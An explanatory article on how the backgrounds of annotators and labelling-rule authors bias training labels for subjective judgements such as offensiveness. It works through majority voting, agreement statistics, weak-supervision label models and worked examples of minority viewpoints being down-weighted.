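# How the background of annotators and labelling-rule authors biases training labels for subjective judgements

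## Labels, labelling rules and judgements with no agreed answer

Machine-learning classifiers that screen online comments for rudeness, hate or harm learn from comments with labels such as "offensive" or "not offensive". Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The labels come from *annotators*, who read and label comments one at a time, or from *rule authors*, who write short programs that label every comment fitting some pattern. Since people differ over what is rude or harmful, the labels may depend on the annotator's or rule author's education, expertise, politics, moral values, demographic group and culture.

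*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of 10,753 tweets, each labelled by five native speakers from the United States hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. One example, slightly reworded so that nobody can trace the original, is "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter". Three workers labelled it "offensive" and two labelled it "not offensive". The tweet contains a swear word but insults nobody, so either answer is defensible under the instructions, which listed profanity as a mark of offensive language but tied it to an intention "to insult or debase a targeted individual or group".

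A classifier usually needs one label per example, so the five votes must be reduced to one, a step called *aggregation*. The most common method is the majority vote, which here yields "offensive" and discards the two dissenting votes. The tweet then enters the training data with the same label as "Crazy idiots. This is batshit bullshit", which all five workers found offensive. Splits of three to two made up 28 per cent of the collection, but Leonardelli and colleagues had deliberately looked for contested tweets. They estimated the share in their original pool of 400,000 at about 12 per cent.

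### Labelling by hand and by rule

Five votes on every comment cost money, and large training sets need many comments. *Weak supervision* is the cheaper route: training a model on labels from many imperfect sources instead of on hand labels. The usual source is a *labelling function*, or labelling rule, which Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision*, define as a function that takes an example and either returns a label or abstains. A rule for harmful comments can be as short as this:

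```
if the comment contains "shit", "idiot" or "kill": HARMFUL
otherwise: ABSTAIN
```

The rule's author has already made several decisions, including which words to list. If "shit" is on the list, the rule marks the Black Lives Matter tweet as harmful, along with every other cheerful use of the word. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) examined the tweets in the same collection that annotators disagreed about and found that swearing was a very frequent reason for the disagreement. Some people find a given swear word hurtful, while for others it has lost its meaning, as in "2nd wave about to be a bitch". A rule author who lists the word decides that it counts as harmful throughout the dataset, despite this disagreement.

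The author also chooses the default, which is set in the second line. If it is HARMLESS instead of ABSTAIN, the rule labels "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)" harmless, in agreement with the workers' majority (again three to two). But it also labels harmless every insult in slang that the author has never come across. Abstaining is more cautious but leaves more comments without a label. The author could also make the first line abstain in some cases, for example when "love" appears near the swear word or when the comment contains a slur that its targets have reclaimed. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) points out that whether a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and a keyword rule has no information about the writer.

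Rule authors are typically subject-matter experts who draw on their own knowledge and a small sample of the data, according to Zhang and colleagues. Projects combine many rules, which overlap and conflict, either by majority vote or with a label model, a statistical model that estimates how accurate each rule is. Mathematically, an annotator can count as one more rule. But a rule author's view of swearing affects a vote on every comment that contains the swear word the rule targets, whereas an annotator's view affects only their votes on the comments they read.

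### Three meanings of "bias"

Writers on labelling use "bias" for at least three things. A framework by Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, helps to keep them apart. For a task with one true answer per item, they write the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μ is the true answer, β the error that comes from the item's own difficulty, ρ the annotator's stable tendency, and σ whatever varies from one occasion to the next.

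*Random error* is the σ term. A tired annotator might mark "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one day and false another. Such mistakes have no consistent direction, so they largely cancel out with enough votes.

*Systematic error against a known answer* appears mainly in ρ. In Chew and colleagues' example, an annotator without medical knowledge repeatedly rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. More votes from equally uninformed people make the wrong label look more certain. A better-informed annotator or a reference book can correct it.

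*A systematic difference of viewpoint* arises where no single μ exists. Chew and colleagues extend their model to such tasks by letting the true label differ between annotators. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, contrasts the question "Does this image contain a bird?", on which people largely agree, with "Is this comment toxic?", where several answers may be plausible. The second question calls for a *subjective judgement*, on which competent people can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Better instructions narrow the range of answers only partly. According to *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), a defining trait of subjective tasks is that no set of labelling instructions can define the concept exhaustively and still fit real cases.

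If nobody is mistaken, it is unclear what a biased label deviates from. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) define label bias as a systematic mismatch between the observed label and the intended target of measurement that differs between groups. They add that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because it exists only relative to that target. For subjective judgements, the target has to be somebody's judgement, so a wider definition suits them better, in which *label bias* is a systematic difference between the labels obtained and those that a stated reference population or standard would give.

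The target population needs to be specified because the majority label can depend on the mix of annotators. Suppose that 30 per cent of one half of a population and 75 per cent of the other half find a comment offensive. Over the whole population the figure is 52.5 per cent, so the majority label is "offensive". If the annotator pool has two people from the first half for every one from the second, the figure drops to 45 per cent and the label flips, even though everyone has answered honestly and carefully. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulate a pool with this two-to-one make-up and apply a method from survey statistics that weights each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the pool. These weights can't be calculated until the population has been specified.

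Definitions in use often leave the matter open. Google's Perspective API, for years a standard toxicity classifier, aims to detect rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments "likely to make someone leave a discussion", in the words of Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. Who "someone" is makes a difference. When participants in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* rated content that Perspective had scored as 90 per cent likely to be toxic, only half of them agreed. (The service stays active only until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.)

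### What agreement between annotators can show

Researchers usually judge the quality of labels by *inter-annotator agreement*, the extent to which different people give the same item the same label. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they match. It flatters the annotators when one label is much commoner than the other, so most studies also report a figure corrected for chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula for the best-known one, Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators:

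κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each call 10 comments in 100 harmful, they would match on 82 by chance alone, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually match on 86, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Fleiss's kappa covers more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing votes and graded scales. Scores tend to be low on subjective tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites 0.27 for a well-known dataset of emotions and 0.46 for one of hate speech. Verbal grades such as "fair" and "moderate" are widely used for these numbers, but James notes that the cut-offs are not universally accepted.

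A low score has several possible causes. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) lists five causes of problems with labels: annotators who don't follow the instructions, instructions that are too vague, items that contain too little information, judgements that depend on personal values, and the wrong kind of annotators for the task. These problems need different remedies, since dismissing annotators, for example, does not make a vague instruction clearer.

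Annotators sometimes disagree because they are careless. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reports near-random agreement among crowd workers on a factual-consistency task and attributes it to poor attention. Carelessness appears to matter much less for offensive language. Of 1,518 tweets with a three-to-two split, Sandri and colleagues attributed the disagreement to subjectivity in 996, ambiguity in 302, missing information in 218 and sloppy work in 2. These figures may understate carelessness, because Leonardelli and colleagues had already removed workers who failed quality checks. The attributions are also one linguist's reading of the tweets (a second linguist, on a sample of 200, reached a kappa of 0.591 with the first), and a linguist can nearly always find a plausible reason for a split without knowing whether the workers were paying attention.

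*Consistency is Key* (2023) had annotators label 50 contested tweets from this same collection twice, two weeks apart. Two different people gave the same answer 68.3 per cent of the time, while the same person repeated their earlier answer only 74.4 per cent of the time. The figures are rough because there were only 16 annotators, and the study failed to separate subjective items from ambiguous ones. Still, much of the apparent disagreement between people on these tweets may come from each person's own inconsistency. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, annotators reviewed their own disagreements. Once they had corrected errors and set aside answers that did not really conflict, full agreement rose to at least 72 per cent on every question, from as little as 34 per cent before, and most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. Mistakes and real differences of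 view evidently occur together, and *VariErr NLI* (2024), which studied judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, found that the differences often hide the mistakes.

High agreement does not prove that labels are good either, because annotators can share a misreading, as Harvey and colleagues stress. An overall score can also hide errors concentrated in one type of item. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) had the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 label news comments. Among comments that human raters considered non-toxic, the model flagged as toxic 12 per cent of those without the word "you" and 51 per cent of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 per cent, respectively. Yue shows that such a pattern can distort a study's conclusions even when kappa is high.

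Majority-vote labels can depend on how ties are counted. In the news comments that Yue used, a comment counts as toxic when *at least half* of its raters call it toxic or very toxic. Two thirds of the comments have four raters, and a two-to-two tie counts as toxic. Under a rule of "more than half", the same ratings would make each tied comment non-toxic.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers measure how well a rule or classifier performs by comparing its output with a set of trusted labels. For example, annotators might call 20 of 100 comments harmful by majority vote, and the keyword rule might flag 10 comments, including 8 of those 20. *Precision* is the share of flagged comments that annotators called harmful, 8 out of 10 or 0.8. *Recall* is the share of comments annotators called harmful that the rule flags, 8 out of 20 or 0.4. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.8 × 0.4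 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.53. It ranges from 0 to 1 (some papers multiply it by 100) and is low if either precision or recall is low.

Precision, recall and F1 all depend on whose labels serve as the standard. If a second group of annotators calls only 10 of the comments harmful, including 6 of the 10 that the rule flagged, all three measures become 0.6, and the rule appears better even though it hasn't changed.

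In Leonardelli and colleagues' experiments, a classifier scored 0.860 on tweets that all five workers labelled the same way and 0.574 on tweets where they split three to two. A worker picked at random from the five would match the majority on a split tweet only three times in five, which makes the lower score less damning. Narrow majorities still carry information. A classifier trained only on split tweets reached an F1 of 0.639, which fell to 0.505 when the researchers replaced the labels with coin flips.

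F1 scores can also fail to reveal a skewed pool of annotators. Eckman and colleagues simulated offensive-language labels from two groups of annotators. Classifiers trained on unrepresentative pools gave probabilities further from the share of people who would call a tweet offensive than classifiers trained on the balanced pool did. The gap widened as the two groups differed more, yet F1 scores barely differed between the classifiers.

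### Kinds of background

"Background" covers several properties of a labeller, which call for different kinds of evidence. *Education* means general schooling. *Subject expertise* is knowledge of the subject being labelled, such as medicine or law, and on factual tasks researchers can test its value against known answers. *Programming skill* matters mainly for rule authors, since someone who knows exactly which words are insulting may still write a pattern that finds "kill" inside "skill". *Demographic group* includes age, gender and ethnicity, which researchers mostly learn by asking labellers. *Politics and values* need a separate questionnaire, because people of the same age and ethnicity hold very different opinions.

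Chew and colleagues put expertise and ideological leaning in the same term of their equation, ρ, because both are stable and both push an annotator's labels in one direction. This is reasonable when a true answer exists, because both then affect how much error the labels contain. But when annotators judge whether a tweet about Black Lives Matter is offensive, their politics may shift the label without making it less accurate, and it is debatable what would count as expertise.

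Many datasets cannot be used to settle such questions because they record too little about the people who made them. Leonardelli and colleagues asked their workers to set political orientation aside when judging election tweets, and left worker identifiers out of the released data to protect privacy. Without those identifiers, readers cannot check whether the two workers who saw nothing offensive in "I love this shit!" had anything in common. The gap is wider for rule authors, because most direct studies of them use factual tasks, and most of the evidence on subjective judgements comes from annotators working by hand.

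## How labelling rules are combined into training labels

When labelling rules conflict, a project needs a way to decide which to follow. If there are no trusted labels to check the rules against, the usual method estimates each rule's accuracy from how often it agrees with the other rules. This saves a lot of work on factual tasks. On subjective tasks, the method can fail to distinguish a rule author who makes mistakes from one whose views differ from those of the other authors.

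*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) presented and named this approach. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned it into a complete system for subject-matter experts, and *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much faster way to do the central calculation. The basic design is still in use, for example in *SALUS* (2026), which applies it to find wrong reference answers in benchmarks that test whether models can translate questions into database queries.

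### From rules to a table of votes

Besides keyword lists, labelling functions can use lookups in existing databases, classifiers trained for a related task and off-the-shelf sentiment tools, according to Zhang and colleagues. One of Snorkel's test tasks was to find statements in medical abstracts that a chemical causes a disease. A rule for this task checks whether the word "causes" appears between the names of the chemical and the disease. It returns "true" if the chemical comes first, "false" if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word is missing.

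The software runs every rule on every example and stores the results in a table, with a row for each example and a column for each rule. Here are four invented rules applied to tweets from the previous section, where +1 means harmful, −1 harmless and 0 an abstention:

| Tweet | "shit", "idiot", "kill": harmful | "love": harmless | "idiot", "moron": harmful | "fire", "burn": harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
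| I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crazy idiots. This is batshit bullshit | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2nd wave about to be a bitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A majority vote leaves the first tweet tied and the last without a label. The five votes on four tweets give a *label density* of 1.25 votes per example. Real tables can be just as sparse. The longer journal version of the Snorkel paper (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) reports densities between 1.2 and 2.3 on five tasks, even though each task used 11 to 33 rules.

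### Estimating accuracy without true labels

The label model in *Data Programming* rests on a simple account of where the votes come from. Every example has one true label Y, either +1 or −1, which nobody observes. Rule *i* votes on an example with probability βᵢ, and when it votes, it is right with probability αᵢ. If both classes are equally common, the probability of a row of votes together with a given Y is

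P(votes, Y) = ½ × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

where the factor fᵢ equals βᵢαᵢ if rule *i* votes for Y, βᵢ(1 − αᵢ) if it votes against Y, and 1 − βᵢ if it abstains.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the rules err independently once Y is fixed, a condition called *conditional independence*. For example, if one rule gets a harmful comment wrong, another rule must not be more likely to get it wrong too. Since Y is unknown, the software adds the probabilities for Y = +1 and Y = −1, then searches for the values of α and β that make the whole observed table most probable.

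This can work without any true labels because, under these assumptions, accurate rules must often agree with each other. Two rules that are each right 90 per cent of the time agree on 82 per cent of examples, whereas two coin flips agree on 50 per cent. A rule that often disagrees with the others therefore gets a low accuracy estimate. The idea predates weak supervision. Dawid and Skene published a method of this kind for human annotators in 1979, and *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes their method as "a popularity contest for labels".

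The model then gives each rule's vote a weight of ln(α / (1 − α)), where α is the rule's accuracy. The weight is 2.20 for an accuracy of 90 per cent, 0.41 for 60 per cent and zero for 50 per cent. The model adds the weights of the votes for "harmful", subtracts those for "harmless", and converts the result into a probability. If the swear-word rule were 80 per cent accurate and the "love" rule 60 per cent, the model would give "I love this shit!" a 0.73 probability of being harmful. Abstentions don't affect the result, because the model assumes that a rule abstains equally often on harmful and harmless examples.

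Ratner and colleagues prove that error falls at the same rate with the number of *unlabelled* examples as it does with the number of labelled examples in ordinary training. The proof requires the votes to follow the model above for some values of α and β, and to contain everything that the example itself could reveal about its label. The second condition easily fails for harmful comments, because the swear-word rule votes the same way on cheerful and hostile swearing. The proof also assumes that there is one Y to recover.

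The gains over simpler methods vary. In the 2019 tests by Ratner and colleagues, final models trained on the label model's probabilities did better than those trained on the unweighted average of the votes on all six tasks, by 0.5 to 5.5 points. Results were less favourable in *End-to-End Weak Supervision* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021), which used other rules and mostly other datasets. Snorkel's label model beat a majority vote in three of the five comparisons, and the basic triplet method, described below, beat a majority vote in only one.

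### Training on the probabilities

The final model is an ordinary classifier that takes only the text of a comment as input, not the votes. Its training accounts for each label's uncertainty. If a comment has a 0.73 probability of being harmful, the penalty for a prediction is 0.73 times the penalty for a certainly harmful comment plus 0.27 times the penalty for a certainly harmless one. Uncertain labels therefore influence the classifier less strongly in either direction.

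The classifier can also label examples that no rule covers. One sentence in the medical abstracts reads "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". All 33 rules abstained on it, yet the trained network correctly identified magnesium as the cause. This generalisation is useful on a factual task, but in a classifier for harmful comments it would extend the rule authors' view of swearing to phrases they had never considered.

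Under the one-truth assumption, a probability of 0.73 means that the model gives a 73 per cent chance that an item's single true label is "harmful", not that 73 per cent of people would find the item harmful. Fedorova, Gusev and Serdyukov (2019), in *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling*, show how much the two can differ. Suppose 210 workers, each known to be 80 per cent accurate, label an item, and 110 say yes while 100 say no. If the item has one true label, 100 votes on each side cancel out and the remaining ten make "yes" practically certain, with a probability above 0.999999. This implies that 100 competent workers were wrong. If each item instead has its own spread of legitimate answers, the best estimate is that about 54 per cent of those answers are "yes".

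Fedorova and colleagues tested both assumptions on seven datasets. Rebuilding Dawid and Skene's model around a spread of answers made its probabilities fit the reference labels better on six datasets, but its top-ranked label was correct more often on only three. So the change mostly affects how certain the labels are. This matters for a classifier trained on the probabilities, because it would otherwise learn to be nearly certain about items on which workers were almost evenly split.

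### The triplet formula

Searching for the best α and β takes many rounds of computation. Fu and colleagues replaced the search with a formula that needs only three rules at a time, which made the estimation 170 times faster on average on their simpler tasks. A reader can also work through the formula by hand to see how a label model handles disagreement.

We assume that every rule votes +1 or −1 on every comment, that the two classes are equally common, and that each rule is equally accurate on both. For rule i, we define aᵢ = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is −1 if the rule is always wrong, 0 if it is no better than a coin flip, and 1 if it is always right.

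If vᵢ is the vote of rule *i*, the product vᵢY is +1 when the rule is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is aᵢ. Multiplying the votes of two rules gives vᵢvⱼ = (vᵢY)(vⱼY), because Y² is always 1. If the rules err independently, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

E[vᵢvⱼ] = aᵢaⱼ

The left side requires no true labels. It is the share of comments on which the two rules agree minus the share on which they disagree. A third rule *k* supplies two more equations of the same form, and solving all three gives

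aᵢ = √( E[vᵢvⱼ] × E[vᵢvₖ] / E[vⱼvₖ] )

The formula does not determine the sign, because three rules that are always wrong agree with each other as much as three that are always right. Fu and colleagues choose the sign by assuming that the rules are better than random on average.

### Three authors from one group and one from another

Suppose that three rule authors belong to group A and one to group B, which might differ in politics, age or culture. Each author's rule matches the judgement of the author's own group on 90 per cent of comments, so all four authors are equally good at putting their group's view into a rule. The rules' errors are independent of one another, and the two groups agree on 70 per cent of comments.

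Two A rules have an agreement product of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Between an A rule and the B rule, the disagreement between the groups also comes in. Agreement on 70 per cent of comments corresponds to 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, so the product is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.256. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

a for an A rule = √(0.64 × 0.256 / 0.256) = 0.80

a for the B rule = √(0.256 × 0.256 / 0.64) = 0.32

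| | Matches own group | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each A rule | 90% | 90% | 2.20 |
| The B rule | 90% | 66% | 0.66 |

When all four rules vote, the B rule never changes the label, because the three A rules together favour one answer by at least 2.20 and the B rule's weight is only 0.66. If the A rules are unanimous and the B rule dissents, the label model assigns the A rules' answer a probability of 99.7 per cent. The finished labels match group A's judgement on about 97 per cent of comments and group B's on about 69 per cent. The weighting gives the B author less influence than a plain majority vote, which would have tied two to two on about one comment in ten.

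The label model's estimate of 66 per cent accurately measures how well the B rule predicts group A's judgement. The rule matches that judgement when it is right about group B and the two groups agree, or when it is wrong about group B and they disagree, which gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. With three authors from group B and one from group A, the same calculation would rate the B rules at 90 per cent and the A rule at 66 per cent.

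An engineer who inspected the votes would find nothing wrong. Every triplet of rules gives 0.80 for the A rules and 0.32 for the B rule. As long as the groups disagree equally often in both directions, the full table of votes also fits the model perfectly, with group A's judgement as Y. A project with one objective truth, three good rules and one poor rule would produce the same table. To tell the two situations apart, the engineer would need information outside the table, such as a record of who wrote each rule or some labels from members of group B.

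Abstentions weaken this result somewhat. In a sparse table, the B rule will often be the only one to vote on a comment, and the label then follows its vote, at a probability of 0.66. An author in the minority can therefore still determine the labels of comments that no other author's rules cover.

### Rules that share their errors

The label model fails in a different way when rules depend on each other. In both versions of the Snorkel paper, Ratner and colleagues give an extreme example in which five of ten rules are identical and no better than a coin flip, while the other five are independent and 99 per cent accurate. A label model that assumes independence estimates that the identical rules are 100 per cent accurate, because they always agree, and that the good rules are 50 per cent accurate. Milder dependence is common in practice, because rule authors write variations of the same search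 pattern or draw on overlapping databases.

*Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) distinguishes methods that assume rules are independent from methods that model the dependence between them. *Data Programming* lets rule authors declare, for instance, that two rules are similar or that one corrects the other. Snorkel searches for correlated pairs automatically. When Ratner and colleagues pooled the 125 rules written by participants in their user study, a label model with learned correlations reached an F1 of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best participant's rules alone.

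Still, Rühling Cachay and colleagues found that popular software and much research assume by default that the rules' errors are independent. They tested this assumption by combining one perfect rule with many copies of a rule that voted at random. Snorkel's label model and the triplet methods did no better than chance. Their own method, which lets a rule's weight vary from comment to comment and trains the weights together with the text classifier, recovered the correct labels even with 2,000 copies. This probably works because a classifier can't learn to predict random votes from text. But it can learn a group's opinions, so the method would probably help a lone rule author from group B less.

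Dependence becomes detectable in the two-group example when a second B author is added. The two B rules have an agreement product of 0.64. For a B rule, *a* is still 0.32 when calculated with two A rules, but it is √(0.64 × 0.256 / 0.256) = 0.80 when calculated with one A rule and the other B rule. No single accuracy fits both results, so an engineer who compares the triplets can see that the assumptions have failed.

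In the standard procedure, Fu and colleagues take the mean or median over all triplets, which makes the conflict easy to miss. For each B rule, three triplets give 0.32 and three give 0.80, so both the mean and the median are 0.56. That corresponds to an accuracy of 78 per cent, which overstates agreement with group A and understates agreement with group B. Averaging is still useful, because performance fell by 23.8 points on average when Fu and colleagues used randomly chosen single triplets instead. Estimates from individual triplets evidently vary a lot in real data, partly through chance, so a conflict between them does not prove that the rule authors form two groups.

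Identifying which rules violate the independence assumption is harder still. Medical statisticians use the same independence model to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests when no definitive test exists. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Standard checks detected a problem in 65 to 74 per cent of the simulated datasets. They flagged the correct pair of tests in only 10 to 12 per cent, and wrongly flagged the other two in 50 to 65 per cent. A project that used such checks to find like-minded rule authors could easily identify the wrong ones.

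Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, got substantially better estimates when they specified in advance which tests were related. When the dependence had to be inferred from the data, the model did reasonably well if the dependence was confined to either the sick or the healthy, but often failed to reach a stable answer on more complex patterns. The equivalent for labelling rules would be to record each author's background while the rules are being written, since the votes alone may not be enough to reconstruct it.

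Some recent methods weaken the independence assumption while still assuming a single true label. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) requires labels to be independent only after accounting for observed features of the text and the annotation process, such as the length of a text that many annotators misread. *JABER* (2026) includes a hidden bias that human and machine labellers can share, so that repeated agreement counts for less. Either method could avoid treating the agreement of three authors from group A as three separate pieces of evidence. But if group B's judgement is just as legitimate, someone still has to decide whose judgement the "true label" should represent, because better modelling cannot settle that question.

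### Whether more rules average out bias

A common piece of advice is to collect more rules, so that the authors' individual biases cancel out. There is a theorem behind it. Ratner and colleagues show that, when the average rule is more than 50 per cent accurate, the advantage of perfect weights over a plain majority vote shrinks exponentially as votes accumulate. It is at most

e^(−2p(ᾱ − ½)²d)

where *p* is the probability that a rule votes on an example, ᾱ the average accuracy and *d* the label density. If every rule votes on every example and the average accuracy is 75 per cent, perfect weights can add up to 29 percentage points with 10 rules but only 0.2 points with 50. By then the majority is almost always right, so there is little left to correct.

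The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to sums of *independent* quantities, so the advice holds for quirks that authors do not share. If one author is unusually sensitive to religious insults and another to sexual ones, a large enough panel will outvote each of them on those insults. The advice fails when authors have opinions in common. In the two-group example, adding more A authors brings the labels closer to group A's judgement, but the labels can never match group B's judgement more than 70 per cent of the time, the rate at which the groups agree.

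Adding authors in the same proportions does not solve the problem either. With nine A authors and three B authors, an average of 8.4 of the 12 votes (9 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1) match group A's view on comments where the groups disagree. The larger panel gives group A a more reliable majority on these comments. Whether this counts as bias depends on the target population. If group A makes up three quarters of it, the panel gives the population's majority view. If the groups are equally large, the labels are skewed, and extra rules from the same mix of authors make the skew more consistent.

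Sparse tables also make averaging difficult, because it needs many votes on the *same* example. Snorkel's tasks have only 1.2 to 2.3 votes per example on average. If each new rule covers comments that earlier rules missed, a project can keep adding rules and most comments will still get only one or two votes.

The same concern applies to labels made by hand. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, studied annotations of sexist comments. They warn that both majority votes and expert decisions can silence minority opinions that are equally valid. *Beyond Majority Voting* describes an alternative: measure how often each pair of annotators agrees, sort the annotators into clusters on that basis, and aggregate the labels within each cluster separately. Applied to rules, this could keep the views of groups A and B apart if each had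 several authors. A single B author would end up in a cluster of one, and the agreement scores could not show whether that author spoke for a group or had just written a bad rule. (Fairness corrections, which adjust the rules themselves, come up in a later section.)

### Annotators as labelling functions

A label model can treat an annotator as one more rule because, as *Data Programming* points out, a labelling function can always encode a manual annotation. An annotator's function returns their answer on the comments they labelled and abstains on all others. Four annotators with the same patterns of agreement as the four rule authors above would get the same weights, so the annotator from group B would have as little influence as the rule author from group B.

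Ratner and colleagues tested the label model on tweets about the weather, many of them ambiguous. For each tweet, 20 workers on a crowdsourcing platform had each chosen one of five sentiment categories. The researchers treated each of 102 workers as a labelling function, combined their votes on 505 tweets with the label model, and trained a text classifier on the resulting labels. The classifier was 65.6 per cent accurate, compared with 68.8 per cent for one trained on the hand-made reference labels and 62.5 per cent for one trained on an unweighted average of the workers' votes.

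These differences come from a test set of only 64 tweets, of which the three classifiers got 42, 44 and 40 right. The experiment demonstrates that the software can handle annotators as sources, but it is far too small to show that weighting them helps. Later tests also favour weighting. Fu and colleagues reached an F1 of 88.9 on a version of the weather task, against 87.3 with a majority vote. On a set of crowd-labelled images, Rühling Cachay and colleagues measured an accuracy of 82.9 per cent with Snorkel's label model and 79.2 per cent with a majority vote. However, image categories mostly have a right answer, and all of these tests score the classifier against a single reference label, so a method would lose no points for discarding a legitimate minority view.

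Annotators still differ from rules in coverage, because the average worker in the weather task labelled only about 99 of the 505 tweets, whereas a rule labels every item it matches. The theory reflects this difference in that proofs for crowdsourcing typically let the number of workers grow without limit, while the proof in *Data Programming* fixes the number of rules and lets the dataset grow. Adding unlabelled comments therefore gives a more precise estimate of how far the existing rule authors agree, but does not add anyone with a different point of view.

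## Three views of what a labeller's background does to the labels

A label model gives little weight to a rule author who keeps disagreeing with the others. Whether it should depends on why the author disagrees, and researchers have three competing explanations. On the *competence view*, some people understand the task better than others, and most disagreement is error. On the *perspectivist view*, background is part of any subjective judgement, so whoever reduces the votes to a single label adopts one group's standard. On the *task-design view*, vague instructions and ill-defined concepts cause most disagreement, and the remedy is to define the concepts better.

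All three views can explain the same results. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) describes a dataset for detecting moralizing passages in texts of several genres. Five project members judged 150 passages, all with the same detailed instructions. Two student assistants with a few months' experience called 23 to 24 per cent of the passages moralizing. The project lead and two doctoral researchers, who had each spent more than a year on the project, averaged 38 per cent. A supporter of the competence view would say that experienced annotators notice moralizing that beginners miss. A perspectivist would say that the experienced annotators have absorbed one research team's idea of moralizing. The paper's explanation, that everyday notions of moralizing are narrower than the project's definition, fits the task-design view. In the dataset's own labels, 73 of the passages (49 per cent) are moralizing,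 well above even the experts' average.

### The competence view

Judging whether a post is hateful takes some skill. The annotator has to know the slang, keep a definition in mind and read the whole post. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) warns that crowd workers without proper training are prone to "keyword-spotting" and may therefore label more posts as hate speech than experts do. Like an automatic swear-word rule, these workers mislabel cheerful posts that contain swearing. Experts are also expected to agree more with one another, which supporters of this view take as a sign that experts are responding to something real in the posts.

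*SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), which describes a competition in detecting online sexism, compared two groups of annotators on 200 posts that already had reference labels. The organisers first hired 176 crowd workers and collected seven labels per post. The majority vote was correct for 96 per cent of the sexist posts but only 4 per cent of the others. Labelling every post sexist would have been about as accurate overall, since 57 of the 200 were. The organisers then recruited and trained 19 self-identified women, whose majority vote was correct for 96 per cent of all the posts. On the most detailed classification of the 57 sexist posts, the women's majority vote was correct for 72 per cent and the crowd workers' for 14 per cent.

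The crowd's labels would be hard to defend as a legitimate point of view. But the two groups differed in gender as well as training, and a score of 4 per cent suggests that many workers misunderstood the task. The comparison is therefore a good argument for training annotators, but it does not show whether the women's background contributed to the difference, or whether a clearer explanation would have improved the crowd's labels.

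Researchers who hold the competence view tend to describe the effects of background as a loss of accuracy. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) report that political inclination, "moral integrity", personality and sexist attitudes all significantly affected "annotation accuracy" among 109 annotators who labelled sexist and misogynistic tweets. Described this way, an annotator with sexist attitudes is like one who labels medical claims without medical knowledge.

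*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to moral content. An independent expert examined posts in which AI models had found substantially more moral content than human annotators had, and agreed with the models in most cases. The paper concludes that human annotators systematically miss moral content. The evidence is thin because it comes from one expert, who reviewed only posts where the models had found more. The expert might have agreed with the humans on posts where they saw moral content and the models did not.

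The competence view also applies to people who write rules. *MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark that grades how language models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked out of kindness. Its grading criteria were written by 53 experts in moral philosophy, 64 per cent of whom had a doctorate. For each dilemma, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert could then add or edit criteria.

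The resulting 23,018 criteria do a job similar to that of labelling functions, since a language model uses them to apply the experts' judgement to answers the experts have never read. Two experts who independently checked whether answers met the criteria reached a kappa of 0.75. This shows that people can apply the criteria fairly consistently, but not that another 53 authors would have written the same ones.

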